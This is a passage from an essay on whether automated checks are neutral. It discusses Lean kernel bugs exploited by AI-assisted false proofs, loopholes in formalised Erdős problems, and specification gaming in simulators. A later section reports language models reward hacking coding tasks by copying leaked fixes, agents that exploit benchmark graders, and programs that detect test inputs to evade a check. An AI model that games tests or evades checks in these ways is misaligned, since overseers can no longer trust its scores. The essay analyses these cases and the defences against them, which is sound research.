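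The Lichess results fit Hart's picture of a fallible scorer. Ambrona could count the server's mistakes only because Article 6.9 fixes the right result regardless of what the server records. But Hart's scorer tries to apply the players' rule and sometimes gets it wrong, whereas the server reliably applied a simpler rule. Its results would not be mistakes if all the players had accepted the simpler rule, but Ambrona's forum post mentions many earlier threads in which players complained about such results.

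In a friendly game of Go, the two players act as scorers when they agree on which stones are dead. Two beginners may agree to remove a group that could have survived, and the resulting score stands. A stronger player watching can still tell that they were wrong, so their decision isn't a matter of scorer's discretion. Under the Tromp–Taylor rules, the players don't decide which stones are dead.

Hart's distinction is less helpful with the first attack on KataGo. Nobody had misapplied the scoring rule or had any discretion in applying it, but the critics preferred another rule. Someone would have to say which game the programs were supposed to be playing before asking whether the scorer got it right.

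At the LG Cup, the lid rule had clear cases, so the referee couldn't have penalised Ke for a stone that was already on the lid. He had to settle the borderline questions of how quickly the stone had to get there and when to interrupt play himself. By Hart's test, this was still an ordinary game with a fallible referee. Even a defender of the referee could think it absurd to decide a title by where a player puts captured stones, but that is a complaint about the rule, and the Korean association dealt with it by changing the rule.

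Chess officials have good reason to keep some of this discretion. According to the preface to FIDE's Laws, a rule that is too detailed could stop an arbiter from finding a fair solution to an unforeseen problem. If a chess clock is faulty, for example, the arbiter replaces it and uses "best judgement" to decide how much time each player should have left. A player whose time later runs out on the new clock may lose under Article 6.9. Everyone can agree on whether a helpmate exists, but the result also depends on the arbiter's decision about the clock, and a different arbiter might have given that player another minute.

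## Is a machine-checked proof as neutral as a checked SAT assignment?

Referees who read new mathematical proofs sometimes miss mistakes for years. A proof assistant such as Lean automates much of this checking. Users write a theorem and its proof in Lean's formal language, and a part of Lean called the *kernel* checks every step. *Type Checking in Lean 4* describes the kernel as the minimum machinery needed to build expressions in Lean's logic and check them.

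In Lean, a proof is an object, and the statement it proves is the object's type. Suppose that Ben comes to dinner whenever Ann does, and Cara comes whenever Ben does. The theorem is that Cara comes whenever Ann does. Lean represents the first fact as a function f that turns any proof that Ann is coming into a proof that Ben is coming. A second function, g, gets from Ben to Cara in the same way. If a is a proof that Ann is coming, then g(f(a)) proves that Cara is, and the kernel checks it from the inside out:

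| Expression | What it proves | Why the kernel allows it |
|---|---|---|
| a | Ann is coming | the theorem supposes it |
| f(a) | Ben is coming | f needs a proof about Ann, and a is one |
| g(f(a)) | Cara is coming | g needs a proof about Ben, and f(a) is one |

If somebody submits f(g(a)) instead, the kernel rejects it because g takes a proof about Ben and a is a proof about Ann. The kernel can also calculate, so it can check a proof that 17 × 23 = 391 by working out the product and confirming that it equals 391.

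Most people don't write proof objects by hand. They write short commands called *tactics*, which search for the steps, or have an AI model write the commands. A buggy tactic does no harm as long as the kernel checks the object it produces. Logicians call this design the de Bruijn criterion, after the mathematician N. G. de Bruijn. Naskrecki, in *Lecture 6 — Auto-formalization of mathematics with Lean*, puts the size of Lean's kernel at a couple of thousand lines.

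### Axioms and compiled code

Every proof starts from axioms, and most Lean proofs need at most three standard ones. One of these lets a proof pick an object from any nonempty collection without showing how. Constructivist mathematicians reject such arguments, but they can still agree with the kernel's result, which is only that the theorem follows from the axioms its proof uses.

A user who can't yet prove a step can write "sorry" in its place, and Lean will treat the step as an extra axiom. According to the Lean Language Reference's *Validating a Lean Proof*, two blue check marks appear beside a theorem when the kernel has accepted its proof, even if an earlier theorem it relies on contains a "sorry". A reader could therefore mistake the theorem for fully proved. To find such gaps, the reader has to have Lean list every axiom the theorem depends on.

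Compiled code can also add an axiom. Long calculations are slow in the kernel, so Lean can turn a calculation into machine code, run it and assume the result. The compiler then becomes part of the trusted base. In September 2026 the security firm Trail of Bits published *A “proof” of Fermat’s Last Theorem that fits the margin*, which exploited a disagreement between Lean's definition of an operation on text and its compiled version. According to the definition, a certain piece of text was empty, but the compiled code returned text that wasn't. These results contradict each other, and a contradiction implies every statement, including Fermat's Last Theorem.

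This proof also had blue check marks beside it, but its list of axioms had a fourth entry, for the compiled calculation. A grader told to accept any theorem with blue check marks would have passed the proof, while one told to allow only the three standard axioms would have failed it. Both would have applied their rules correctly. Trail of Bits stress that the kernel was not at fault.

How much checking a proof needs depends on who wrote it. The Lean Language Reference distinguishes honest proofs, which may contain mistakes, from malicious ones, which are written to mislead, and it advises users to treat unreviewed AI-generated proofs as malicious. For these it recommends the tool comparator. The person who sets the problem writes the theorem's statement in one file, and the solver submits a second file with the proof. Comparator checks that the theorem statements in the two files match exactly,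 including definitions, that the proof uses only permitted axioms, and that the chosen kernels accept the proof. In its strictest mode, it runs several kernels written by different people. Users still have to trust comparator, the isolated environment in which it runs the solver's code, and Lean's logic, and to assume that the kernels don't all fail on the same proof.

### A "disproof" of the Collatz conjecture

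In July 2026 two kernels failed on the same proof. The proof concerned the Collatz conjecture, which is that every positive whole number eventually reaches 1 if you keep halving it when it is even and multiplying it by 3 and adding 1 when it is odd. Starting from 7, this gives 22, 11, 34, 17, 52, 26, 13, 40, 20, 10, 5, 16, 8, 4, 2 and 1.

On 25 July, Ramana Kumar published a Lean proof that the conjecture is false, which he had produced with the help of AI. The proof contained no "sorry", and Lean's kernel accepted it. So did a week-old version of nanoda, a separate kernel that Chris Bailey wrote in another programming language.

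On 28 July, Kiran Gopinathan cut the proof down to a short proof of False, the statement that is never true, and reported the bug to Lean's developers. According to Leonardo de Moura's *Postmortem for Lean kernel soundness bug #14576*, they had a fix ready one hour later. Joachim Breitner reviewed the fix, and a corrected version of Lean came out the same day.

The two kernels had unrelated faults. When a definition nests one kind of object inside another, Lean's kernel builds auxiliary definitions. In doing so, it dropped parts that seemed to play no role and never checked them. Nanoda did check those parts, but elsewhere it failed to confirm that an expression referred to the right kind of object. The part of Kumar's proof that Lean's kernel skipped contained something that the old nanoda would wrongly accept. Lean's ordinary input checks would have caught the problem, but the proof bypassed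 them by sending the definition directly to the kernel.

A week before Gopinathan's report, Jeremy Chen had reported the nanoda bug and Bailey's project had fixed it. Kumar thinks the timing was a coincidence but can't rule out that the AI model had seen Chen's report. Breitner suggested another explanation, that models strong enough to find such bugs had only recently become available.

### How did anyone know that it was wrong?

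The conjecture had no known proof, so nobody could cite one to reject the disproof. Computers had confirmed that every starting number up to at least 2^68 reaches 1, but a larger number might not.

Kumar's proof depended on the bug rather than on a real counterexample, which might have been easy to check. A loop of positive numbers that never reached 1 would refute the conjecture, and anyone could confirm it by arithmetic without trusting Lean. If the procedure allowed negative numbers, −5 would start such a loop, leading to −14, −7, −20, −10 and back to −5. A positive number whose sequence grew forever would also refute the conjecture, but no finite list of steps would show that.

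Gopinathan's short proof settled the matter, because a kernel that accepts a proof of False can be made to accept any statement. Its acceptance of the Collatz disproof was therefore no evidence about Collatz. This reasoning relies on a standard outside the program, namely that a usable logic must not prove a contradiction. De Moura could also appeal to a more specific standard. Lean's logic requires every part of a definition to have the right type, and one part of Kumar's definition didn't. He therefore calls the fault a bug in the implementation, not a flaw in the theory behind Lean. As with Bitcoin's 184 billion extra coins, the checker had departed from its specification.

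If the program were the whole specification, every statement that Lean can express, including the Collatz conjecture, would have been both provable and refutable on 27 July.

This proof's conclusion invited suspicion because it claimed to settle a famous question. A faulty proof of a dull but true lemma would have been just as invalid, but presumably far fewer people would have looked at it.

### Do more kernels help?

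Checking a proof with two kernels protects less against a deceptive solver than multiplying their error rates would suggest. If each kernel wrongly accepted one randomly chosen bad proof in a million, and their mistakes were independent, both would accept only one in a trillion. But a solver who wants to deceive the kernels doesn't submit random proofs, and needs to find only one that exploits faults in both, such as the proof of July 2026. De Moura still recommends using an independent kernel, since the deception needed two separate bugs, but he adds that users must keep both kernels up to date.

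Kernels can also share a fault. *Lean4Lean* (2024) presents independent reimplementation as one of three ways to make a checker more trustworthy, along with testing and formal verification. But the Lean4Lean kernel, which is written in Lean itself, is closely based on the official kernel and inherited the July bug. In August 2026, Daniel Selsam of OpenAI reported three more faults that let a proof of False get past Lean, all found with the company's internal models. According to the Lean Language Reference's *Lean 4.34.0 (2026-09-14)* (2026), nanoda rejected the false proofs that exploited one of these faults but accepted one that exploited another. Lean4Lean probably didn't have that second fault, so it was the better check in this case despite being less independent than nanoda.

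One of the August bugs made the kernel's verdict depend on the order in which it compared expressions. The kernel kept a record of which expressions it had found to be equal, and earlier comparisons could change its answer to a new one. An earlier flaw affected honest users too. The Lean Language Reference's *Lean 4.33.0 (2026-08-10)* (2026) explains that the kernel used to give up on deeply nested proofs when it ran out of a kind of memory whose size varied between machines, so a proof could pass on one computer and fail on another. Lean's developers replaced this varying limit with a fixed one that users can raise.

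Other proof assistants have had kernel bugs too. In March 2026, people working with Anthropic's Claude found seven in Rocq (formerly Coq). Machine Logic's *Why is it all in the kernel?* mentions that developers have also found such bugs in Isabelle.

The Lean Kernel Arena is a public website that compares Lean kernels. In late November 2026 it listed 36 entries, some of them variants of one another, written in languages that include COBOL and the typesetting language TeX. Each kernel has to reject 97 invalid proofs and accept 150 valid ones. The site ranks kernels first by how many invalid proofs they accept, then by how many valid ones they reject, and then by speed. Lean4Lean rejected all the invalid proofs but also some valid ones, including a 1.5-gigabyte file named "navier-stokes-euler" that the official kernel accepts.

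The Arena also has 30 tests with no expected verdict. Its organizers let a kernel either accept or reject these, because as far as they know neither answer lets a false theorem through, and such cases rarely matter in practice. The official kernel and the fastest entry, nano-lean, give opposite verdicts on 11 of them. Competent graders could not disagree like this about a SAT assignment. A rule for grading Lean proofs is neutral on these cases only if it specifies the kernel, and preferably the version.

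Developers can also prove a kernel correct, as others have done for some SAT proof checkers. Lean now comes with two verified kernels, con-leche and con-ron. In the November round, neither gave a wrong verdict, although each declined nine of the 247 tests that have an expected answer. Even a perfect implementation would not show that Lean's logic is free of contradictions. By Gödel's second incompleteness theorem, no one can prove this within the same logic unless the logic is contradictory, so people have to rely on other arguments and on experience.

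### Which theorem did the kernel check?

Pollack (1997), in *How to Believe a Machine-Checked Proof*, splits the problem of trusting a formal proof into two questions, "Is it a theorem?" and "What theorem is it?" A program can answer the first, but a person has to answer the second because it requires comparing a formula with an idea in somebody's head.

Naskrecki gives the example of a mathematician who wants to prove that every prime greater than 2 is odd. A careless user, or an AI model that translates the sentence into Lean, could write instead that if p is prime and p = 4, then p is odd. Lean accepts a short proof of this. No number is both prime and equal to 4, so the theorem is true but applies to no actual number. Every kernel in the Arena could correctly accept it.

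Familiar symbols can mislead a reader too, because their meaning depends on definitions in Lean's mathematical library. Division by zero is undefined in ordinary mathematics, but Lean's library sets x/0 to 0 so that division always gives a number. In the natural numbers, 2 − 3 is also 0. *Some Junk Theorems in Lean* collects odd results that follow from such conventions. For instance, a library theorem gives a value for the Riemann zeta function at 1, where mathematicians normally leave it undefined. These conventions are harmless to users who know them, but a statement involving division may mean something unexpected when the divisor is 0.

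Pollack points out that to find out what a formal proof proves, a reader needs to study only the formal statement, the definitions behind it and any extra assumptions. This can be far less work than reading the whole proof. Trail of Bits put the length of Anthropic's formal proof of Fermat's Last Theorem at 13 million lines, but the theorem itself fits on one line: for any whole number n greater than 2, no positive whole numbers a, b and c satisfy a^n + b^n = c^n. Other theorems need pages of definitions just to state.

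### Erdős problems with a loophole

Paul Erdős posed hundreds of mathematical problems, and volunteers have translated many of them into Lean so that AI systems can try to solve them. Erdős sometimes worded the same problem differently in different papers, and a translation may preserve a mistake in his wording.

Problem 124 on the Erdős Problems website is about sets of numbers d, such as 3, 4 and 7, for which the fractions 1/(d − 1) add up to at least 1. For 3, 4 and 7, the sum is 1/2 + 1/3 + 1/6 = 1. The question is whether every large enough whole number is a sum of powers of the numbers in the set, with each power of each number used at most once. At the end of November 2025, Boris Alexeev announced that Aristotle, a theorem-proving system from the company Harmonic, had found a proof in Lean within hours.

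The version that Aristotle solved counts 1 as a power of each number (3^0, 4^0 and 7^0), which makes the problem much easier. In order, the powers are 1, 1, 1, 3, 4, 7, 9, 16 and so on. The three 1s make every number up to 3. Adding the 3 extends this to 6, the 4 extends it to 10 and the 7 to 17. If N is the next power on the list, then for each chosen number d, the powers of d before N add up to at least (N − 1)/(d − 1). The fractions 1/(d − 1) add up to at least 1, so all the earlier powers together add up to at least N − 1. Each new power is therefore at most one more than the total so far, so it leaves no gap, and every whole number can be made.

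In the harder version the powers start at 3, 4 and 7 themselves, so the list begins 3, 4, 7, 9 and 16. No sum of these numbers equals 1, 2, 5 or 6, so the argument fails. Terence Tao explained online that Erdős had left out a key condition in two of the papers that posed the problem, and that without it the answer follows from a known result. The kernel correctly accepted Aristotle's proof, and the formal statement matched what Erdős had written in those papers. Whether Aristotle had solved the problem depended on which paper a person took as the specification.

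Problem 728 had a loophole that takes one line to exploit. It asks for infinitely many whole numbers a, b and n such that a! × b! divides n! × (a + b − n)!, where a and b are each at least some fixed fraction of n and their sum exceeds n by more than a multiple of log n. (Here n! is the product of the whole numbers from 1 to n.) Choosing a = n makes both products equal to n! × b!, so the first trivially divides the second. The original wording allows this, and a Lean proof that used it would pass.

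People on the Erdős Problems website worked out what Erdős had probably meant and added upper limits on a and b that rule out the trick. In January 2026 Kevin Barreto used Aristotle and OpenAI's GPT-5.2 Pro to prove the corrected version in Lean. Tao described the result as in the spirit of the problem as the community had reconstructed it. No checker could have done the reconstruction, since the only written specification had the loophole.

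### The Navier–Stokes and Yang–Mills prizes

The Clay Mathematics Institute offers a million dollars for each of its Millennium Prize problems and asked experts to write the official descriptions. For the Navier–Stokes equations of fluid flow, Charles Fefferman listed four statements and asked for a proof of any one of them. In two of them, a smooth flow with no outside force always stays smooth. In the other two, a flow can break down, and a smooth outside force is allowed.

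These options are not exact opposites, because a statement from each pair would be true if a flow broke down only when something pushed it. Live Science reported in *"Why would you ruin your career?"* that OpenAI's proof of September 2026 was of a breakdown with an outside force. That was enough to prove one of Fefferman's statements, but it didn't show whether a fluid can break down without one. Tristan Buckmaster and Levent Alpöge showed in November that it can, and Tao discussed their result in a blog post whose title begins *Unforced Euler singularity, unforced Navier-Stokes singularity*. Their result is stronger because no force at all counts as a smooth force.

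A computer can check versions of both proofs. A kernel can confirm that each one proves its own statement, but it can't determine which statement people should call the Navier–Stokes problem. Fefferman's description defines the problem for the prize, and a mathematician with other interests can reasonably prefer the version without a force. The Clay Institute also doesn't award prizes just because a kernel has accepted a proof. Its rules require publication, a wait of at least two years, and general acceptance by mathematicians.

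The description of the Yang–Mills problem leaves more to expert judgment. Arthur Jaffe and Edward Witten asked for a proof that quantum Yang–Mills theory exists in four dimensions and has a "mass gap", meaning that its lightest particle has some mass. To show that the theory exists, a solver must construct one with mathematical properties at least as strong as those in two published sets of axioms. A Lean user has to turn this into definitions before the kernel can check a proof. If the definitions were too weak, a simpler object might satisfy them.

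OpenAI released a computer-checked proof of the existence half of the Yang-Mills prize problem in October 2026. A committee of five outside experts accepted it in November, in *Proof by OpenAI of the existence of Quantum Yang-Mills Theory*, by Douglas, Gross and colleagues. They also said that the earlier human work behind the proof had not received proper credit. Lean can't check whether credit is proper, or whether a set of definitions describes the theory that physicists use. The mass gap was still open in late November, so the Lean check and the committee's review covered only half of the prize problem.

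### Is proof a social process?

The debate about what a formal check can establish is older than most proof-checking software. In *Social Processes and Proofs of Theorems and Programs*, De Millo, Lipton and Perlis (1979) argued that mathematicians come to believe a theorem through a social process, in which an author explains the proof to colleagues, referees read it, and others restate it, generalize it and use it in their own work. Almost none of these theorems gets a complete formal derivation. In 1879 Alfred Kempe published a proof that four colours are enough for any map, and it stood for eleven years until Percy Heawood found the flaw. De Millo and colleagues stress that other mathematicians find such errors without using formal logic.

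They were mainly criticizing program verification, the use of formal proofs to show that software is correct. These proofs are long and dull, so nobody discusses them informally or looks for a more elegant version. Without that process, they argued, a person can only accept such a proof "blindly, as a pure act of faith", or not at all.

The computer scientist Leslie Lamport replied the same year in *Letter to the Editor*. In a later comment on the letter, he credits the paper with some excellent observations but objects that it offered a false choice between engineering that ignores verification and the view of verification's most naive supporters.

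In reply to the charge of blind faith, Pollack agrees that belief in a proof requires social mechanisms, and proposes independent checking as the mechanism for formal proofs. Readers need to understand only a simple program that checks the steps of a million-step proof, not the proof itself. This program can be shorter than an ordinary journal proof. Experts can referee a few such programs, and everyone can reuse them. Pollack recalls a remark by J Moore, a developer of the early system NQTHM, that for years its code was longer than all the proofs it had checked, so the proofs would have been easier to read.

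One drawback of this approach is that belief in the theorem now depends partly on facts about the physical world, such as whether a computer works. Paulson (2022), in *The de Bruijn criterion vs the LCF architecture*, adds that an independent checker won't satisfy a sceptic who wants assurance without computers, because the checker is also a large amount of code. He recommends making formal proofs as readable as possible, so that the sceptic can follow the argument.

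The bugs of 2026 count against Pollack's hope that experts could make a checker trustworthy mainly by reading it. Lean's kernel was public and far shorter than the proofs it checked, yet faults remained until people searched for them with powerful AI models. But De Millo and colleagues were wrong to think that formal proofs can't gain credibility gradually. A proof that has passed one kernel becomes more credible when it passes a second kernel written by different people, and more credible still when it passes again after a round of repairs. The people who made the repairs also behaved much like the mathematicians in the 1979 paper. Gopinathan turned a long, opaque proof into a short one that others could examine, and Breitner reviewed the fix.

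Their account fits best when people are settling what a theorem means, which no kernel can help with. Volunteers corrected problem 728 by discussing it, comparing versions and trying easy cases, much as De Millo and colleagues describe.

One advantage of formal proofs over refereed papers is that users can correct a fault in the kernel and then recheck every stored proof. The Arena's largest test is Lean's main mathematical library, which has more than 280,000 theorems by Naskrecki's count. The official kernel checks it in about 34 minutes, and nano-lean takes about one minute.

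## What happens when a simulator's bugs decide the score?

Researchers often score AI systems in a simulator, a program that computes the effect of each action in a game or a physical scene. Anyone who reruns it with the same code, starting state and actions should get the same score, just as anyone who runs the same Lean kernel on a proof should get the same verdict. But the program may not match the rules its designers intended.

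In 1997 Robert Feldt tried to design a controller for the brakes that stop aircraft landing on a carrier. He used an evolutionary algorithm, which makes random changes to candidate designs, scores them in a simulator and builds on the best ones. Lehman, Clune and colleagues (2018) report in *The Surprising Creativity of Digital Evolution* that nearly perfect controllers appeared almost at once, even for heavy bombers. These controllers braked so violently that the force became too large for the computer to store, and the simulator sometimes recorded it as zero. Zero force meant no stress on the pilot, so the score was perfect, although the landing would presumably have killed a real pilot. Feldt became suspicious only because he had expected the problem to be hard. Rerunning the simulator would have confirmed the score.

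Even a standard approximation can produce false scores. When Karl Sims evolved simulated creatures to swim, some of them twitched small body parts and shot through the water at impossible speeds. His simulator used Euler's method, which treats speeds and forces as constant for a short time step h and then recalculates them. The effect is easy to see with a weight on a frictionless spring. Let x be the weight's position, v its speed and ω a number that is larger for faster springs. Each step gives

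new x = x + hv, new v = v − hω²x.

The energy is proportional to v² + ω²x². Putting in the new values gives

(1 + h²ω²)(v² + ω²x²),

so the energy grows at every step, whereas a real spring's energy would stay the same. With h = 0.01 seconds and ω = 10, it grows by 1 per cent per step and reaches 2.7 times its original value after a second. With ω = 100 it doubles at every step, so fast twitching pays far better than slow swimming.

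### Three kinds of fault

Feldt's controllers and Sims's swimmers both benefited from a program that departed from its rules, in these cases the laws of motion.

The rules themselves can also be incomplete, even when a program applies them exactly. Lehman and colleagues describe an evolved lens system that performed twice as well as two designs that earlier researchers had thought were probably the best possible. It met every formal requirement, but one of its lenses was more than 20 metres thick because nobody had thought to set a maximum thickness.

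Sometimes the program and the rules are correct but someone has set the starting conditions wrongly. In 1996 David Moriarty and Risto Miikkulainen were evolving controllers for a simulated robot arm that had to reach a point in midair. After a change to the simulator, evolution took five times as long. The arm's main motor turned out to be switched off, so it couldn't turn directly towards distant targets. Instead it moved its elbow slowly away from the target and whipped it back, which swung the whole robot round. The arm did reach the target under the simulated physics, but the researchers had been testing a different robot from the one they intended.

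Researchers can't always say whether a fault lies in the simulator or in the reward, because the label can depend on how the fault is fixed. *AI Finds A Way* (Dharna, Lu and colleagues, 2026) describes agents that were trained to fight battles in the video game StarCraft II. The agents learned to run out of the area in which they controlled their units, and the game's built-in AI then took over and did the fighting. Their rewards were rising, and the researchers thought they were learning to win. The researchers fixed the problem by changing how the simulator handled its boundary, so Dharna and colleagues classify the case as a weakness in the environment. They would have classified the same behaviour as the result of a flawed reward if the researchers had penalized the agents for leaving.

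### A million points in Q*bert

In the Atari game Q*bert, the player completes a level by hopping from platform to platform. In *Back to Basics*, Chrabaszcz, Loshchilov and Hutter (2018) used an evolution strategy, a simple method from the 1970s, to train neural networks to play it. At each step, the method adds random noise to the network's 1.7 million weights to make 798 variants, plays a game with each, and combines the best 50 into the next network.

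One of the resulting networks finished the first level and then jumped around, apparently at random. The platforms blinked and the score rose to nearly a million before time ran out, but the game didn't move on to the second level. According to Lehman and colleagues, the previous record was about 24,000.

The trick didn't always work. The network scored low in 22 of 30 test games, each of which began with up to 30 idle moves. Its average score across all 30 games was 263,242, with a standard deviation of 433,050. The researchers' other two training runs averaged 16,673 and 5,137, and the best run of a rival algorithm averaged 12,775.

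Chrabaszcz and colleagues call this an in-game bug, although they don't know what causes it. They cite no written rule that the game broke. They seem to have relied on the ordinary expectation that finishing one level leads to the next, which most players would probably share. Lehman and colleagues say the original developers of Q*bert didn't know about the bug, but those developers had worked on a different version. Although they called it a bug, Chrabaszcz and colleagues included the score of 263,242 in their table of results.

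In another trick, the network repeatedly lured an enemy into following it off the edge. Chrabaszcz and colleagues write that the player loses a life each time but earns enough points from the enemy's death to gain a new one, which would mean the network was using the game's normal scoring, though in an odd way. Lehman and colleagues write that the game fails to count the lost life, and call this a known bug. Chrabaszcz and Hutter co-wrote both papers. Watching the number of lives could settle what happened, but someone would still need a rule about whether to count the points.

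Even the size of the score depends on such a rule. Q*bert's counter goes back to zero after 99,999, so a player who earned 950,000 points would see 50,000 on the screen. The researchers counted all the points, but a contest that used the final screen would have given a much lower score.

### When is the original program the rule?

Researchers normally run Atari games in an emulator, software that imitates the old console so that the original game code can run on a modern computer. Repeating the same button presses on a real console would help to show where the Q*bert bug comes from. If the game moved on to the second level, the bug would probably be in the emulator. If the platforms blinked on the real console too, the emulator would be working correctly, because it is meant to copy the console, including its bugs.

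Even then, players would have to decide whether the game's code is the rule or only its programmers' attempt to write one. Defenders of The DAO's attacker faced the same question. Someone comparing learning algorithms on Atari games can reasonably say that the code defines the task and count every point, but it is just as reasonable to leave out the million points when measuring how well a network plays Q*bert as people understand it.

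Researchers can check a physics simulator's results against how the real world behaves. William Punch worked with physicists to find low-energy arrangements of carbon atoms, using the physicists' well-tested model of the forces between atoms to score each arrangement. The search put all the atoms at the same point. The physicists asked why the algorithm had violated the laws of physics, and Punch's team asked why the physics model had allowed it. Both questions were fair, but neither side could defend the result, because real carbon atoms don't behave like that. The physicists corrected the model, but the search then produced a result that broke another physical law, and they ended the collaboration.

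A test on physical hardware avoids simulator bugs, but it can still give a high score to a result that shouldn't count. In an experiment that Dharna and colleagues retell, Jon Bird and Paul Layzell evolved a real electronic circuit that was supposed to produce a steady 25 kHz signal. The winning circuit scored almost perfectly by acting as a radio, picking up waves from nearby computers that happened to look steady during the two-millisecond test. An engineer who needed an oscillator would reject the circuit because it produced no steady signal of its own.

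Experts can also judge similar behaviour differently. Antoine Cully and his colleagues wanted a six-legged robot to have many ways of walking in case it was damaged. They had an evolutionary algorithm search for a gait for every combination of how often each foot touched the ground, and assumed the robot couldn't walk without using any of its feet. In simulation, it flipped onto its back and walked on its elbows. Lehman and colleagues list this among the legitimate solutions, which makes sense because a damaged robot might need an unusual gait. Dharna and colleagues describe a simulated humanoid that slid on its hips with its feet in the air. They compare it to the elbow-walking robot but call its behaviour an exploit. Lehman and Jeff Clune worked on both papers. The humanoid hadn't broken a rule either, since its researchers had deliberately removed the one that ended a trial when the robot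 fell over.

### Coding tasks with the answer left inside

Language models now train in environments with similar faults. For a typical coding task, the builder takes a bug report from a public software project, copies the project and resets the copy to a point before the fix. Hidden tests fail on the old code and pass once the bug is fixed, and the model earns a reward if its version passes them. *Coding or Cheating?* (2026) points out that a badly prepared copy can still contain the project's later history, including the fix. The fault is then in the starting conditions, and the tests may still work correctly.

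*Maco-RL* (2026) reports that models found such answers in both training and evaluation. On a task from the web framework Django, a model used a standard command to display the old fix, changed the function to match and checked the result. In another environment, a model copied the missing code from a folder left over from building the software. The researchers removed the revealing history, the leftover files and other copies of the code. They also protected the test files so a model couldn't raise its score by changing them.

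The researchers called this reward hacking, meaning that the model earned the reward without doing the intended task. *Coding or Cheating?* distinguishes solving a problem by reasoning about the code from recovering the existing solution from the environment. Forbidding the model from copying an existing solution makes sense in a test of ability, but a programmer at work would waste time by ignoring a fix that a colleague had already written. If the copied fix is correct, the tests should pass it, but the score doesn't show whether the model could have repaired a bug that nobody had fixed before.

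Other exploits target the software that runs and grades the tasks. Buntz (2026) reports in *How a Berkeley team broke 8 major AI benchmarks* that researchers at the University of California, Berkeley, built an agent to exploit this software. It scored 100 per cent on six benchmarks, about 98 per cent on a seventh and 73 per cent on an eighth, without solving a single task. The tests can also be faulty. OpenAI retired SWE-bench Verified, a widely used coding benchmark, after finding flawed tests in 59.4 per cent of the problems it audited.

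Training may make exploits more common. *Reward Hacking Benchmark* (2026) compares two related models, DeepSeek-V3 and DeepSeek-R1-Zero, on the same tasks. DeepSeek-R1-Zero, which had additional reinforcement learning (training that rewards a model for high scores), exploited weaknesses in the evaluation much more often. We would expect this if training strengthens any behavior that earns points, including exploits.

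Security tests have also had setup errors. Anthropic told its model Claude that it had no internet access while it searched for a hidden piece of text in a fictional company's systems, but a misconfiguration had left the machines connected. A review of 141,006 runs found three incidents, involving six runs. The statement about internet access was meant to describe a closed test, and an outside organization affected by a run had never agreed to take part. Claude arguably broke no stated rule, however, because the instructions set no limits on where it could look. In the UK AI Security Institute's December 2026 test, a setup error gave two OpenAI models more access to a simulated company network than intended. Mathur reports in *OpenAI GPT-6 Astra and GPT-6.2 Astra solve hardest cybersecurity simulation* that the test's next version will test starting positions inside and outside the network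 separately.

### Replaying a game in another program

Researchers can look for a fault by recording the starting state, random numbers and actions, then replaying them in a simulator that somebody else has written. If the scores differ, at least one of the programs has departed from the shared rules. Work by David Ha and Jürgen Schmidhuber shows why a second environment helps. They trained an agent to play the video game Doom inside a neural network that had learned to imitate the game. The agent found a way of moving that stopped the simulated monsters from shooting fireballs, or put the fireballs out as they formed. Ha and Schmidhuber warn that such a strategy will fail in the actual game, so researchers can check for it by running the agent there.

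A replay in a second program won't reveal an omission that both programs share. Two optical simulators could give the same result for the 20-metre lens, and two faithful Atari emulators should both reproduce any bug in the game's own code. Copying the starting state also copies any mistakes in it, such as a disabled motor or a forgotten fix.

Two physics simulators can disagree even when neither has a programming error. Reducing the time step for the slower spring from 0.01 to 0.001 seconds cuts its false energy gain over one second from 170 per cent to about 11 per cent. Researchers therefore have to decide how large a difference to tolerate. In a long simulation, small differences may also grow until the same actions lead to very different outcomes.

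### Fixing the seed and the version

A *seed* is the number from which a program generates its random choices. Fixing the seed, the software version and anything else that can vary lets others reproduce a score exactly. But it doesn't make the score more accurate, and a single seed can be misleading. The Q*bert network exploited the bug in only eight of its 30 test games. A researcher who fixed one of those eight starts would have got almost a million every time, while one who fixed another start would have concluded that the network was mediocre.

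Agents can also adapt to a fixed test. Charles Ofria wanted to stop self-copying computer programs from evolving to copy themselves faster, so he tested each mutant separately and removed it if it was faster than its parent. Because he always used the same test inputs, the programs evolved to recognize them and stop copying themselves during the test. When Ofria varied the inputs, the programs adapted by only sometimes performing the tasks that made them faster, so some still passed. He finally solved the problem by tracking copying speeds along each line of descent while the programs were running normally.

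Keeping an old version of a simulator preserves its bugs, but fixing them makes new scores hard to compare with old ones. Researchers who kept the old agents can rerun them in the fixed simulator, but the old scores alone aren't enough to tell how many points came from the bugs.

### Deciding in advance what counts

Organizers can decide which exploits to forbid before anyone competes. A rule against "exploits" leaves each grader to decide what counts as one. For Q*bert, a more exact rule would exclude points scored between the completion of one level and the start of the next. Any grader could apply that rule, and it would remove the million points without anyone having to explain the bug.

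Organizers have to find the exploits before they can write such rules. *MiMo-V2.6* (2026) describes sending a "hack agent" through the training environments, closing the gaps it finds, and repeating until it finds no more. According to Doan and Anderson in *Creator of Test That OpenAI Models Tried to Cheat Sounds Alarm*, the researchers behind ExploitGym, a test of hacking ability, assumed that models would look for shortcuts and built in a way to detect them.

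A more capable agent may still find a flaw that earlier ones missed. In the dungeon game NetHack, one standard task is to reach a character called the Oracle several levels down. In 2024 Martin Klissarov and his colleagues trained an agent partly on a language model's judgments of what looked like progress, and it succeeded 40 per cent of the time. They found that it stayed on the first level, killed a yellow mold and ate it. This made it hallucinate, so nearby monsters kept changing their appearance. When one of them looked like the Oracle, the program that checked for success counted the task as complete. Earlier algorithms tested on the task hadn't found this trick, but that was poor evidence that the check was sound.

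Organizers can prepare for such surprises by promising to publish scores both with and without any exploit they discover. People who race to finish video games often keep separate records for runs with and without glitches, although the players of each game still have to agree on what a glitch is.

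## Which features make a check neutral, and can they do so completely?

The most neutral checks share seven features. The first is a complete specification, fixed before anyone sees the answer. For example, speedrunners who keep separate records for runs without glitches need to list the glitches before anyone races, because if they write the list after watching a record attempt, they already know whose record each entry will disqualify. The other six features are discrete inputs that can be read only one way, a procedure that always ends with yes or no, a verdict that doesn't depend on a time or memory limit, no stored answer that has to be trusted, a checker short enough for someone else to rewrite, and a way to settle disputes by running the check again.

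### What goes wrong without them

When a specification is incomplete, graders fill the gaps with their own standards, as the Thai bar examiners did when candidates reached the right conclusion without citing the right section. Adding the missing rule afterwards makes later verdicts neutral, but not the verdict on the answer that exposed the gap, because the people writing the rule know whom it will help, as Ethereum's users did after the theft from The DAO.

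A grader can check discrete values exactly, such as which square a chess piece is on or whether a SAT variable is true. Graders who measure lengths or forces have to round them and choose a tolerance, so one checker can find that two circles overlap while another finds that they don't.

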